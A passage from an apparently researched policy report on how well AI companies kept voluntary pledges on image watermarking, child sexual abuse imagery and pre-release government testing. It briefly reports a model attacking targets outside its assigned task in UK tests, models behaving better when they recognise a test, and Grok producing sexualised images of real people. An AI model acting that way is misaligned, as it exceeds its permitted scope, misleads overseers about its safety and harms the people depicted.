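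Ten of the 50 systems came from companies running their own models. Four of these companies, Adobe, Google, OpenAI and Stability AI, had signed the White House commitments, and all four marked their images. Four of the six that had not signed also marked theirs: Ideogram, Midjourney, Runway and xAI. The signatories used sturdier methods, either Content Credentials or a watermark, while Ideogram, Midjourney and xAI relied on ordinary metadata that anyone can edit. The comparison is small, and signing may not explain the difference. Adobe, for example, had been working on Content Credentials for two years before it signed.

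Images often lacked marks when they were made outside the developer's own product. Stability AI's app, DreamStudio, watermarked its images, but the researchers found no marks on images from three Stable Diffusion models that they ran through the standard tool on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Many apps that rely on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, another developer, also produced images without the watermark those companies use. A developer can therefore keep its promise for its own product while most people use its model through products that do not mark their output.

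### Tests of social platforms

The Washington Post posted one Sora video to eight social platforms in October 2025. The file carried Content Credentials stating that OpenAI's tool had made it, but all eight platforms removed them. Only YouTube told users that the clip was altered or synthetic, and it put the notice in a description that viewers had to open. One video cannot give a reliable failure rate, but around the same time Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

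Five months later, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports improvement on every platform except Instagram. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), from IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, explains why the results still differed so much.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What the platform recognised |
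|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Content from Google and OpenAI, but not Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | Content from Meta and OpenAI, but not Google |
| YouTube | About half | All content from OpenAI, but none from Meta |
| TikTok | About a third | No content from Meta |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | Some images from Meta |

Incompatible formats caused much of the problem. Meta's generator recorded the AI origin of an image in a standard metadata field, while Google and OpenAI put the same information in Content Credentials. Instagram appeared to read the first format and LinkedIn the second. Pinterest read both but could not interpret the more complex version of Content Credentials that Google used. Meta sits on the steering committee of the group that oversees Content Credentials, yet it did not seem to be adding them to images from its own website.

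These failures happened even though the auditor used mainstream generators whose makers had promised to mark their output, and did not try to hide that the content was AI-generated. Someone who wants to deceive voters can use a generator that doesn't mark its output, or remove the metadata before posting. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, thought the platforms had the skill to adopt Content Credentials and lacked only the will to prioritise it.

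### Whether the accord limited deepfakes in 2024

The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the result of a major election in 2024, but it counted deepfake robocalls impersonating candidates among that year's harms. The disinformation may also have had effects too small or diffuse to trace.

Labels probably deserve little of the credit. If platforms were failing to label two-thirds of AI-generated posts in October 2025, after another year of development, they probably didn't label most of them during the 2024 campaigns. This is an inference, because nobody ran the same audit in both periods.

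The accord could also have worked by leading companies to block deceptive requests before an image existed. Some of the generators that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested refused to make the fake picture of Trump, and such refusals do not depend on a platform preserving a label. But Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) found that restrictions on images of public figures varied across the major AI platforms. To credit the accord with preventing deceptive images, one would need to know how many requests the signatories refused because of it, and how many of those users then gave up instead of moving to another tool. The signatories had no agreed measures for reporting their progress, and the Brennan Center could not check what they did report.

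Other explanations for the quiet outcome of 2024 do not depend on anything the companies did. False campaign messages, photographs and videos were common long before generative AI, as Governing noted, so campaigns could already mislead voters without it. AI may have added little to what was already circulating. The open-source gap also weakens the case for the accord, because people determined to make deepfakes had tools it did not cover. This evidence is also indirect and cannot show how much each factor mattered, but it does make the quiet outcome a poor argument that the promises worked.

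### What the law now requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that offer AI generators, to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. Deployers, the organisations that use the generators, must tell people when an image, sound or video is a deepfake. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The duties cover free and open-source systems, but they apply only to finished systems such as apps and websites, not to the models underneath them.

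The EU had planned to apply these rules from August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed part of the timetable a few weeks beforehand. Providers of systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026 must mark their output from that date. Providers whose systems were already on the market have until 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

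Companies can also sign a voluntary EU code of practice that explains how to comply. Signing helps a company show that it is meeting its legal duties, an incentive that the White House and Munich promises did not offer. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories by 18 November 2026, of which 103 had signed the section on marking. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among them. Midjourney and xAI are not on the list, but the law still applies to them.

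California's rules also began on 2 August 2026, after legislators postponed them from January. They cover companies whose generators have more than one million monthly users and are available to the public in the state. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* requires these companies to offer a free tool that shows whether their own system created or altered an image, video or sound recording. The fine is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. State and local authorities can sue, but Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that private citizens cannot.

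From 1 January 2027, California will require large platforms, the weakest link in the audits, to detect information about the origin of content and let users see it. Requirements for makers of cameras and other recording devices start in 2028. In August 2026 legislators were still considering another bill, SB 1000, that would change the Act again.

The first check under the new laws found many companies unprepared. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven had none, and that only one of the available detectors recognised every image from its own company's generator. Still, the laws appear to have prompted some action that the promises had not. Some of the companies committed publicly to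 watermarking only after the laws took effect, and in September EBU Spotlight, a European Broadcasting Union publication, reported that Meta and TikTok had introduced detectors in recent months. Meta had promised the White House in July 2023 to develop one.

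## Preventing AI-generated sexual abuse imagery

In 2024, AI companies made two sets of promises to stop their tools from producing sexual abuse imagery. Labeling such an image as AI-generated does little for the person shown, because the image harms them even when viewers know it is fake.

### What the companies agreed to do

On 23 April 2024 ten companies adopted the "Safety by Design" principles. Thorn had written them with some of the companies and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that promotes responsible technology. Thorn (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Stability AI, the film-effects company Metaphysic, and Civitai, a site where people share image models. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined in July. The principles cover child sexual abuse material (CSAM), whether photographed or generated.

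The September commitments also cover sexual images of adults who did not consent. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI made all three, according to the White House (2024). Common Crawl, a non-profit that supplies web data to developers, made only the one on sourcing data.

| Stage | Thorn principles, April 2024 | White House commitments, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Avoid risky sources, remove and report any CSAM, and address the risk of mixing pictures of children with adult sexual content | Source data responsibly, keep abuse images out, and remove nude images "when appropriate" |
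| Testing | Test models for abusive output throughout development and use the results in training | The same, for images of adults and children |
| Release | Assess models before hosting them, block abusive requests and output, and let users report problems | None |
| After release | Remove abusive models and "nudifying" services from platforms and search results | None |

Wang and colleagues found that the September 2024 text adopted some of their recommendations. Its testing clause is more precise than the 2023 text, in which companies promised only "generally" to protect children. Five companies promised to use "feedback loops and iterative stress-testing strategies in their development processes" to guard against models producing sexual abuse images. Outsiders can ask for records of those tests. Common Crawl made only one commitment, which fits its role because it has no model to test.

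The newer text still has no pass mark, deadline or duty to report. The companies promised to remove nude images only "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model", and each company decides when that is. Meta (2024) added a similar qualification, committing to apply the Thorn principles "as appropriate".

The September clauses on sourcing data and stress-testing closely follow the wording of Thorn's principles, which Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had already accepted in April. For those three companies, the new elements were the protection of adults and the removal of nude images. Adobe, Cohere and Common Crawl had not signed the Thorn principles, so they took on more new commitments in September.

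### Why training data matters

Image models learn from very large collections of captioned pictures, which developers mostly gather automatically from the web. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, published a study of the contents of LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to images with their captions. The German non-profit LAION had compiled the list, and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion models had learned from parts of it.

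Thiel compared digital fingerprints of the linked images with those of known abuse images, and had child-protection organisations verify matches so that he did not have to view the images himself. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed about a thousand. LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with help from groups including the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery and has it taken down.

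The suspected entries were a minute fraction of the dataset, so they do not by themselves explain what the models could produce. According to Thorn, a model may produce abusive output by reproducing the kind of material it has seen, or by combining things it has learned separately, such as adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children. Deleting every known abuse image prevents only the first. Signatories therefore also promised to address the mixture of content in their training data, and the September commitment on nude images could matter even for a dataset with no illegal material.

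Cleaning a dataset also does not change models already trained on it. *Safety by Design*, Thorn's first annual progress report (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), notes that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still the most popular base model among offenders on dark-web abuse forums in November 2024.

### What the signatories reported

The Thorn signatories had agreed to publish their progress regularly, and Thorn recommended a report every quarter. According to *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025), only Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic agreed to report quarterly, while the eight larger developers agreed to report once a year. The larger developers' first annual report appeared in October 2025, a year and a half after they signed.

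Companies could answer Thorn's survey, supply links to documents they had already published, or both. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI supplied only links. Companies that answered the survey could also choose whether Thorn compared their answers with their promises and listed what they had "not yet implemented". Thorn published such lists for Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral, but not for Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. The smaller companies therefore look worse partly because they accepted more scrutiny.

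The companies' reports varied just as much in detail. Google reported writing over 19,000 adversarial prompts and evaluating more than 700,000 model responses in 2024. Anthropic said it had tested all its models for child-safety risks and had found and reported 859 uploads of abuse material. OpenAI described its detection systems at length but gave no counts of what they caught, and its answer on cleaning training data was a single sentence.

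Some of the figures are hard to interpret. Mistral reported that it had audited 100% of its datasets for CSAM, but Portnoff and Simpson explain that this figure refers to its nudity filter. Such filters can miss abuse images that contain no nudity or that differ in quality from commercial pornography. By October 2024, Civitai had counted more than 400 blocked uploads of models built to produce CSAM, according to Thorn (2025), but the annual report lists 380 since Civitai joined. Civitai may have changed how it counts. Thorn did not audit any of the figures.

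Civitai also gave the clearest admission of an unkept promise. It reported removing 258 models built to produce CSAM, but it did not test newly uploaded models before hosting them and had not added safeguards to all versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its site. It relied heavily on users to report bad models, so a model could circulate before anyone acted. Civitai blamed a shortage of computing hardware and the lack of automated tests. In October 2024 it had reported no new progress, citing other priorities.

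The law makes testing difficult for all developers. Meta told Thorn that US federal law prohibits creating CSAM, even to test a safety system. Developers can test how a model responds to related requests, but that leaves some doubt about whether it could produce CSAM. Metaphysic's testing was also limited, as it had run only two trial exercises and had put off regular red-teaming.

Mistral's answers suggest that legislation influenced some of its plans more than the pledge did. It was waiting for the final details of the EU's AI Act before deciding how to mark AI images, setting up a unified testing process and adding child-safety information to its model documentation. Mistral bought its image generation from Black Forest Labs, which had not signed the principles. Thorn found that Mistral had yet to confirm what safeguards its supplier used against abusive images.

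Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) nevertheless concluded that the approach works when companies apply it rigorously. It credited signatories with blocking hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content and removing hundreds of abusive models. But these figures measure activity, and a rise in blocked requests can mean better detection or more attempts. Thorn also has a commercial interest, since it sells detection tools and OpenAI is a customer.

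### The dispute over Amazon's training data

In January 2026 a Bloomberg investigation raised questions about Amazon, which had not answered Thorn's survey. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, and Amazon filed the "vast majority" of them after finding abuse material in its training data, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Amazon and its subsidiaries had made 64,195 reports of all kinds in 2024. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting service, called the 2025 volume "an outlier" and questioned where the data came from and what safeguards Amazon had.

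The reports came from Amazon matching its training data against a database of known images of real victims, as Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, pointed out. NCMEC's total therefore can't be used to count what AI tools produced. Many people had mistakenly taken the reports as a sign of a surge in AI-generated images.

Amazon said it had obtained the material from external sources and could give no further details. When it set up the reporting channel in 2024, it warned NCMEC that it would not have enough information to make reports investigators could act on. Judging by its scans, Amazon was keeping its promise to detect and report abuse images. It is much less clear whether it also kept its promise to source data responsibly, because outsiders cannot tell which sources it used or whether it stopped using them.

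A high count is also an unreliable measure of failure, because a company that scans everything will report more than one that scans little. Treating Amazon's number as proof of the worst conduct would reward the company that scans least. Metaphysic found no abuse images in its data, but it uses only footage that film studios supply.

US law requires companies to report apparent CSAM that they discover, but not to search for it. Amazon's decision to scan is therefore better evidence that the pledge may have had an effect than the reports themselves. Amazon began reporting through this channel in the year it signed the Thorn principles, which is consistent with such an effect, but it may have had other reasons.

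### How much imagery is circulating

Available counts of AI-generated abuse images have risen since the companies signed. The IWF (2026) found more of these images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that analysts assessed 6,310 photorealistic still images that met the legal definition of CSAM, compared with just over 4,500 the year before.

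The rise has not been steady. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a total of 8,029 images and videos for 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, according to the IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM*. If the two counts are comparable, still images fell by about a third in 2025, and the latest rise starts from that lower level.

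Children are also reporting more images of themselves that they believe are fake. A British removal service received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may come from ordinary editing software, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026).

None of these counts measures compliance directly. They depend on how hard analysts search and how many children come forward, and they do not show which company's model made an image. Offenders can keep using old open models no matter how carefully OpenAI or Google guards a new one. The figures show that the promises failed to bring the problem under control, but they do not show how much worse it might have been without them.

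### Grok and the companies that did not sign

The largest public scandal involved a company that had joined neither agreement. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people. Grok produced sexualised images of women and, in some cases, children, and many of the images appeared in public replies on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

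X restricted the feature on its platform to paying subscribers, then announced in mid-January that it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothing. The British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations.

xAI had signed neither commitment. It is absent from Thorn's original list, from the White House's list and from the eleven companies in Thorn's 2025 annual report. The company therefore broke no promise under either text, although the safeguards that Grok lacked were much like those the Thorn signatories had agreed to. OpenAI, for instance, had told Thorn that it restricts edits to images of minors and blocks sexual content involving them.

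The difference between xAI and the signatories may not be due to the pledge, because companies chose whether to sign, and those already willing to restrict sexual content had less to lose by signing. The episode is stronger evidence that one widely used product outside the agreements could produce abusive images on a scale that careful conduct by the signatories could not offset.

### The laws that followed

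The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and had until May 2026 to set up a process for doing so. The Federal Trade Commission can act against platforms that don't comply. Senators introduced the bill in June 2024, three months before the White House announced the companies' commitments on image abuse, so those commitments did not prompt it.

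The Act covers publication and removal. It does not require developers to clean training data or test models before release, which were the main promises companies made in 2024.

The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the 2026 law that also changed the timetable for labelling, added a ban to the AI Act on AI practices that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. Large companies that violate it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

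Britain has made it illegal to adapt an AI model to create CSAM or to distribute such a model. Developing one carries a prison sentence of up to five years. The IWF wants the government to also require companies to build safer models. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, responded to calls for regulation by saying that "nothing is off the table". The American and European laws apply to xAI whether or not it agrees to them, unlike the promises of 2024.

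## Letting governments test models before release

The companies that signed the image-abuse agreements mostly tested their own models and reported their own results. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked that public bodies test new models too, before their release. Rishi Sunak, who hosted the summit as prime minister, told delegates that until then only the companies developing new models had tested their safety, and that this had to change (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*).

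### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley Park

The official record of the agreement is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement of about two pages. It names ten countries and the European Union, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. All "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society.

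The participants also acknowledged that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment. Developers accepted responsibility for designing and running tests, and governments recognised that they had an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries.

None of the companies committed to handing over a model. The statement doesn't specify a minimum testing period, a level of access, or what should happen if a model does badly. The closest thing to a promise is a "shared ambition" to work together to put the session's outcomes into practice.

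Sunak described a firmer deal, announcing a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's existing "privileged access" to their models, which the written statement does not mention. In a press release the same day, the UK government (2023) presented the plan as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for determining whether their models were safe. Six months later, the government still referred to the "groundbreaking agreements" reached with the companies at Bletchley.

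### Politico's report of April 2024

By then Politico had reported that companies had not provided most of the promised access. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, which summarised the article, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with UK AISI before deployment, and only London-based Google DeepMind had. Anthropic had just released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful language model then publicly available, without giving the institute any time to test it first.

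Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should have to comply only with American regulations. Other sources at the companies worried that testing might leak trade secrets or delay releases.

Meta's argument has some support in the Bletchley statement, which gives each government a role in evaluating models developed in its own country. But the statement also preserved the responsibilities of countries where companies deploy their models. The question was whether Meta had kept a voluntary promise, and nobody had accused it of breaking a British regulation. Clark's objection was practical, and UK AISI was only five months old. Still, Google DeepMind had managed to give it access, and Anthropic did so later in 2024 with Claude 3.5.

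Readers of the newsletter disagreed about whether a promise had existed. One suspected that the supposed agreement was only the summit's statement on testing. Another thought the companies had probably made a verbal commitment, because none of them denied it when Politico asked. The companies broke no specific promise in the published text, but they did fall short of what Sunak had announced on their behalf. Leaving the terms vague suited both sides, because Sunak could claim an agreement on testing before release and the companies kept control of their models.

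### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) obtained clearer terms in memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum sets up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also study how to evaluate and reduce risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements.

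Unlike the Bletchley statement, each memorandum paired a specific company with a specific tester and provided for access to the company's models. The agreements were still voluntary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described them as not legally binding, so the institute could not go to court if a company released a model without sharing it.

NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, had said the evaluations built on President Biden's executive order and the companies' White House commitments. The Trump administration revoked the order and renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but the testing continued. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists CAISI among the outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI examined the model's safeguards and its cyber,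 biological and chemical capabilities.

OpenAI therefore kept giving the American government access after the administration that had asked for it left office. It may have found the tests useful, and it may also have hoped that cooperation would make binding rules less likely. Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that OpenAI and Anthropic were building closer relationships with testing bodies while developers were backing away from broader pledges.

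### What a tester actually gets

"Access" can mean a few days with a chatbot or several weeks with a version that has no safeguards. Testers need a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests to find out what a model can do, and the version the public will use to find out whether the safeguards work. To provide the first, developers can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests or supply a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions and hasn't been trained to refuse harmful ones.

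The Future of Life Institute compared the arrangements for leading models in November 2025, relying partly on the companies' answers to a survey.

| Model | Outside testers | What they could use | Longest access before release | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Early versions | No figure given | Testers, after company review |
| GPT-5 | Nine named groups, including UK AISI and CAISI | Early and near-final versions, with and without safeguards | Two to three weeks | Testers, after company review; no approval needed for tests of the released model |
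| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | A preview version with filters off | Three to five weeks | Google wrote the reports itself |
| Grok 4 | Unnamed | A version without refusal training or filters | More than five weeks | Testers, after company review |

The Future of Life Institute found no mention that outsiders had tested Meta's Llama 4 before its release, although Meta had taken part in the Bletchley session.

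Longer access does not necessarily make a better test. xAI reported the longest access in the table but did not name its testers, so nobody can ask them what they found. OpenAI gave its testers less time but named them, and METR published its full report on GPT-5. OpenAI still made the final decision on which of the testers' findings went into its system card, and both OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own summaries of what outsiders had found.

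Testing an early version of a model allows more time, but the company may keep changing the model afterwards. Testing just before release avoids this problem but leaves little time to fix anything. OpenAI gave its testers both early and near-final versions of GPT-5, which partly solves the problem.

Even when a model is tested before public release, the company may already be using it internally. OpenAI's outside tests finished after broad deployment inside the company, according to the Future of Life Institute, while xAI reported that its tests finished beforehand. The 2023 and 2024 commitments focused on public release, so they offered little protection against harm from a model that only the developer's staff are using.

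UK AISI and CAISI can warn a company and suggest changes, but none of these arrangements lets them block a model's release. The public may not hear about a warning. By late 2025 UK AISI had evaluated more than 30 models, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, and had mostly shared the results within government and with the companies.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

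A year later, Google, the only company Politico had credited with giving UK AISI early access, faced the most detailed accusation of breaking its word. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, it claimed that the model beat its rivals on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published no safety report.

Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* on 9 April that the lack of a report appeared to break the White House commitments, the G7 code of conduct and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that Google signed in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul commitments required companies to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders took part in assessing a model's risks. A Google spokesperson told them that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but did not answer their questions about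 whether the British or American institute had evaluated the model.

Google's main explanation was that the release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that Google used such releases to gather feedback from a limited group and improve the model. Doshi said Google would publish the safety report when the model went into full production. But as TIME pointed out, Google had by then opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

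The model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the documentation "meager". He thought Google either had not finished its safety testing or had a new policy of holding back the results until every user had the model. Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that it would publish one fuller report for each family of models.

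The first version of the card did not mention outside testing, according to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with detailed results. The document reported "significant" improvements in areas such as hacking, though not to a dangerous level, and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. Google appears to have published a longer report in late June.

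On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI, which wants a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Press reports gave the number of British parliamentarians who signed it as 60, while PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights. The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" and made three requests:

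1. Define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model.
2. Publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models.
3. State, for each release, which government bodies and independent groups are testing the model, and when.

The signatories wrote that the model card had appeared a month after release, which slightly overstated the delay. The card appeared after three weeks, but Google didn't mention outside testers until a month after release.

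Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. A spokesperson said the company's models, Gemini 2.5 among them, went through rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers" (also reported in Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The company also named three outside testers to TIME: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it confirmed that UK AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

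Whether this broke the promise to test depends on what "deploying" means. In Seoul, companies had agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". If Google deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, UK AISI tested it too late. If deployment meant launching the finished version, Google could still describe tests in April or May as pre-deployment. The Future of Life Institute's comparison seems to use this second meaning, since it lists outside testers as having "pre-deployment" access to a version labelled "Preview 05-06". If the label is a date, that version came out six weeks after the public first used the model.

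The lawmakers had the better definition of "deployment", because testing before deployment is meant to find dangers before people are exposed to them, and hundreds of millions of people could already use the model. Even under that definition, Google did not necessarily breach its commitment, because the words "as appropriate" let it decide whether it needed an outside evaluation at all.

The case against Google is stronger on disclosure. The promise to explain the role of governments and other outsiders applied regardless of when deployment began, and Google took five months after the release to say whether UK AISI was involved. The Seoul text allowed companies to withhold information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details, but saying whether UK AISI was involved seems unlikely to have done either.

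Google was quicker with its next major model, Gemini 3, publishing safety results alongside its release in November 2025, according to the newsletter thezvi. The newsletter still criticised Google for not naming its outside testers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that these testers had examined "a similar earlier version" of the model. Google's own evaluations found no material change in capability between that version and the final one, so the value of the independent tests depended partly on Google's judgement. A few weeks later, when it announced a partnership with UK AISI, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as partners in testing its models, including Gemini 3.

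Like Google, OpenAI and xAI were late to publish safety reports. OpenAI took 22 days to release one for its Deep Research tool, and xAI had published none for Grok 4 by the end of August. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that his group had concentrated on Google DeepMind because the company was based in London.

### Testing in 2026

Politico found that OpenAI and Anthropic were withholding their models in 2024, but by 2026 both companies were working with UK AISI. The institute reported on its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April and of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September.

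UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In simulations, the model sometimes attacked targets outside its assigned task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute reported this on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI may have seen the results earlier, but they were published too late to affect the initial release. The work on Mythos Preview is also evidence that UK AISI had access, but it doesn't show that the institute influenced Anthropic's decision about who could use the model.

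Private testers had even less time with Astra than was typical in 2025. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, five business days with the model before its public release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but then received only four business days. Under a voluntary standard that several testing organisations have adopted, independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that testers often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

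### How much the testing has achieved

Government testing is arguably the most successful of the commitments. UK AISI had no evaluation process in November 2023 and had tested more than 30 models about two years later. Companies that had withheld their models later gave it access, even though testing can delay a release and exposes an unreleased product to outsiders, two of the objections Politico's sources had raised.

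Government spending probably explains part of the change. At Bletchley, governments planned to invest in public testing, and a company can't share a model with an institute that has no staff able to examine it. Without UK AISI and its American counterpart, the promise might have remained as vague as it was in 2023. It is therefore hard to credit the change to the companies' pledge alone, but the summit seems to have mattered.

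It is less clear how much the tests reveal. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results hold outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, thought evaluations were becoming less accurate as AI systems became more complex. A system that can act on its own or work with other systems has many more ways to behave differently from one occasion to the next.

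Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching. If so, a model could pass a test because it is safe or because it has noticed the test. More testing time alone would not solve this problem.

Conrad Stosz, chair of an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, considered evaluations among the best available evidence on safety. Mallen thought there was now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat at a task, they don't do it to pursue a long-term goal. A test can support a limited conclusion like this without proving that a model is safe to release.

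Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free use of company products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and some people on a project it reported on had close personal relationships with company employees. Google pays its outside evaluators for their time. Accenture, a consulting firm whose evaluators will work inside Anthropic, raises a similar concern because it also helps promote Anthropic's products to businesses.

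Some of these ties are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, pointed out that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. A government institute doesn't need a company's fees, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs the company's permission to see a model before release, and a critical report could make that permission harder to get next time.

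Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms to evaluators. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be. According to NPR, no such law exists, and the EU's AI Act recommends but does not require that large developers use outside evaluators.

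## The Seoul commitments to publish safety frameworks and thresholds

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would set limits in advance, such as how much help with building weapons is too much for a model to give. Testers can detect that help, but someone still has to decide where the limit is.

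### What the companies signed

The full text is available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy documents. In its eight numbered paragraphs, each company promised to:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and monitor how close its models come to them;
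3. explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, including by protecting unreleased model weights;
4. set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and neither develop nor deploy the model if it cannot keep the risks below that level;
5. keep investing in its ability to do all this;
6. assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources;
7. tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information;
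8. explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing its models and its framework.

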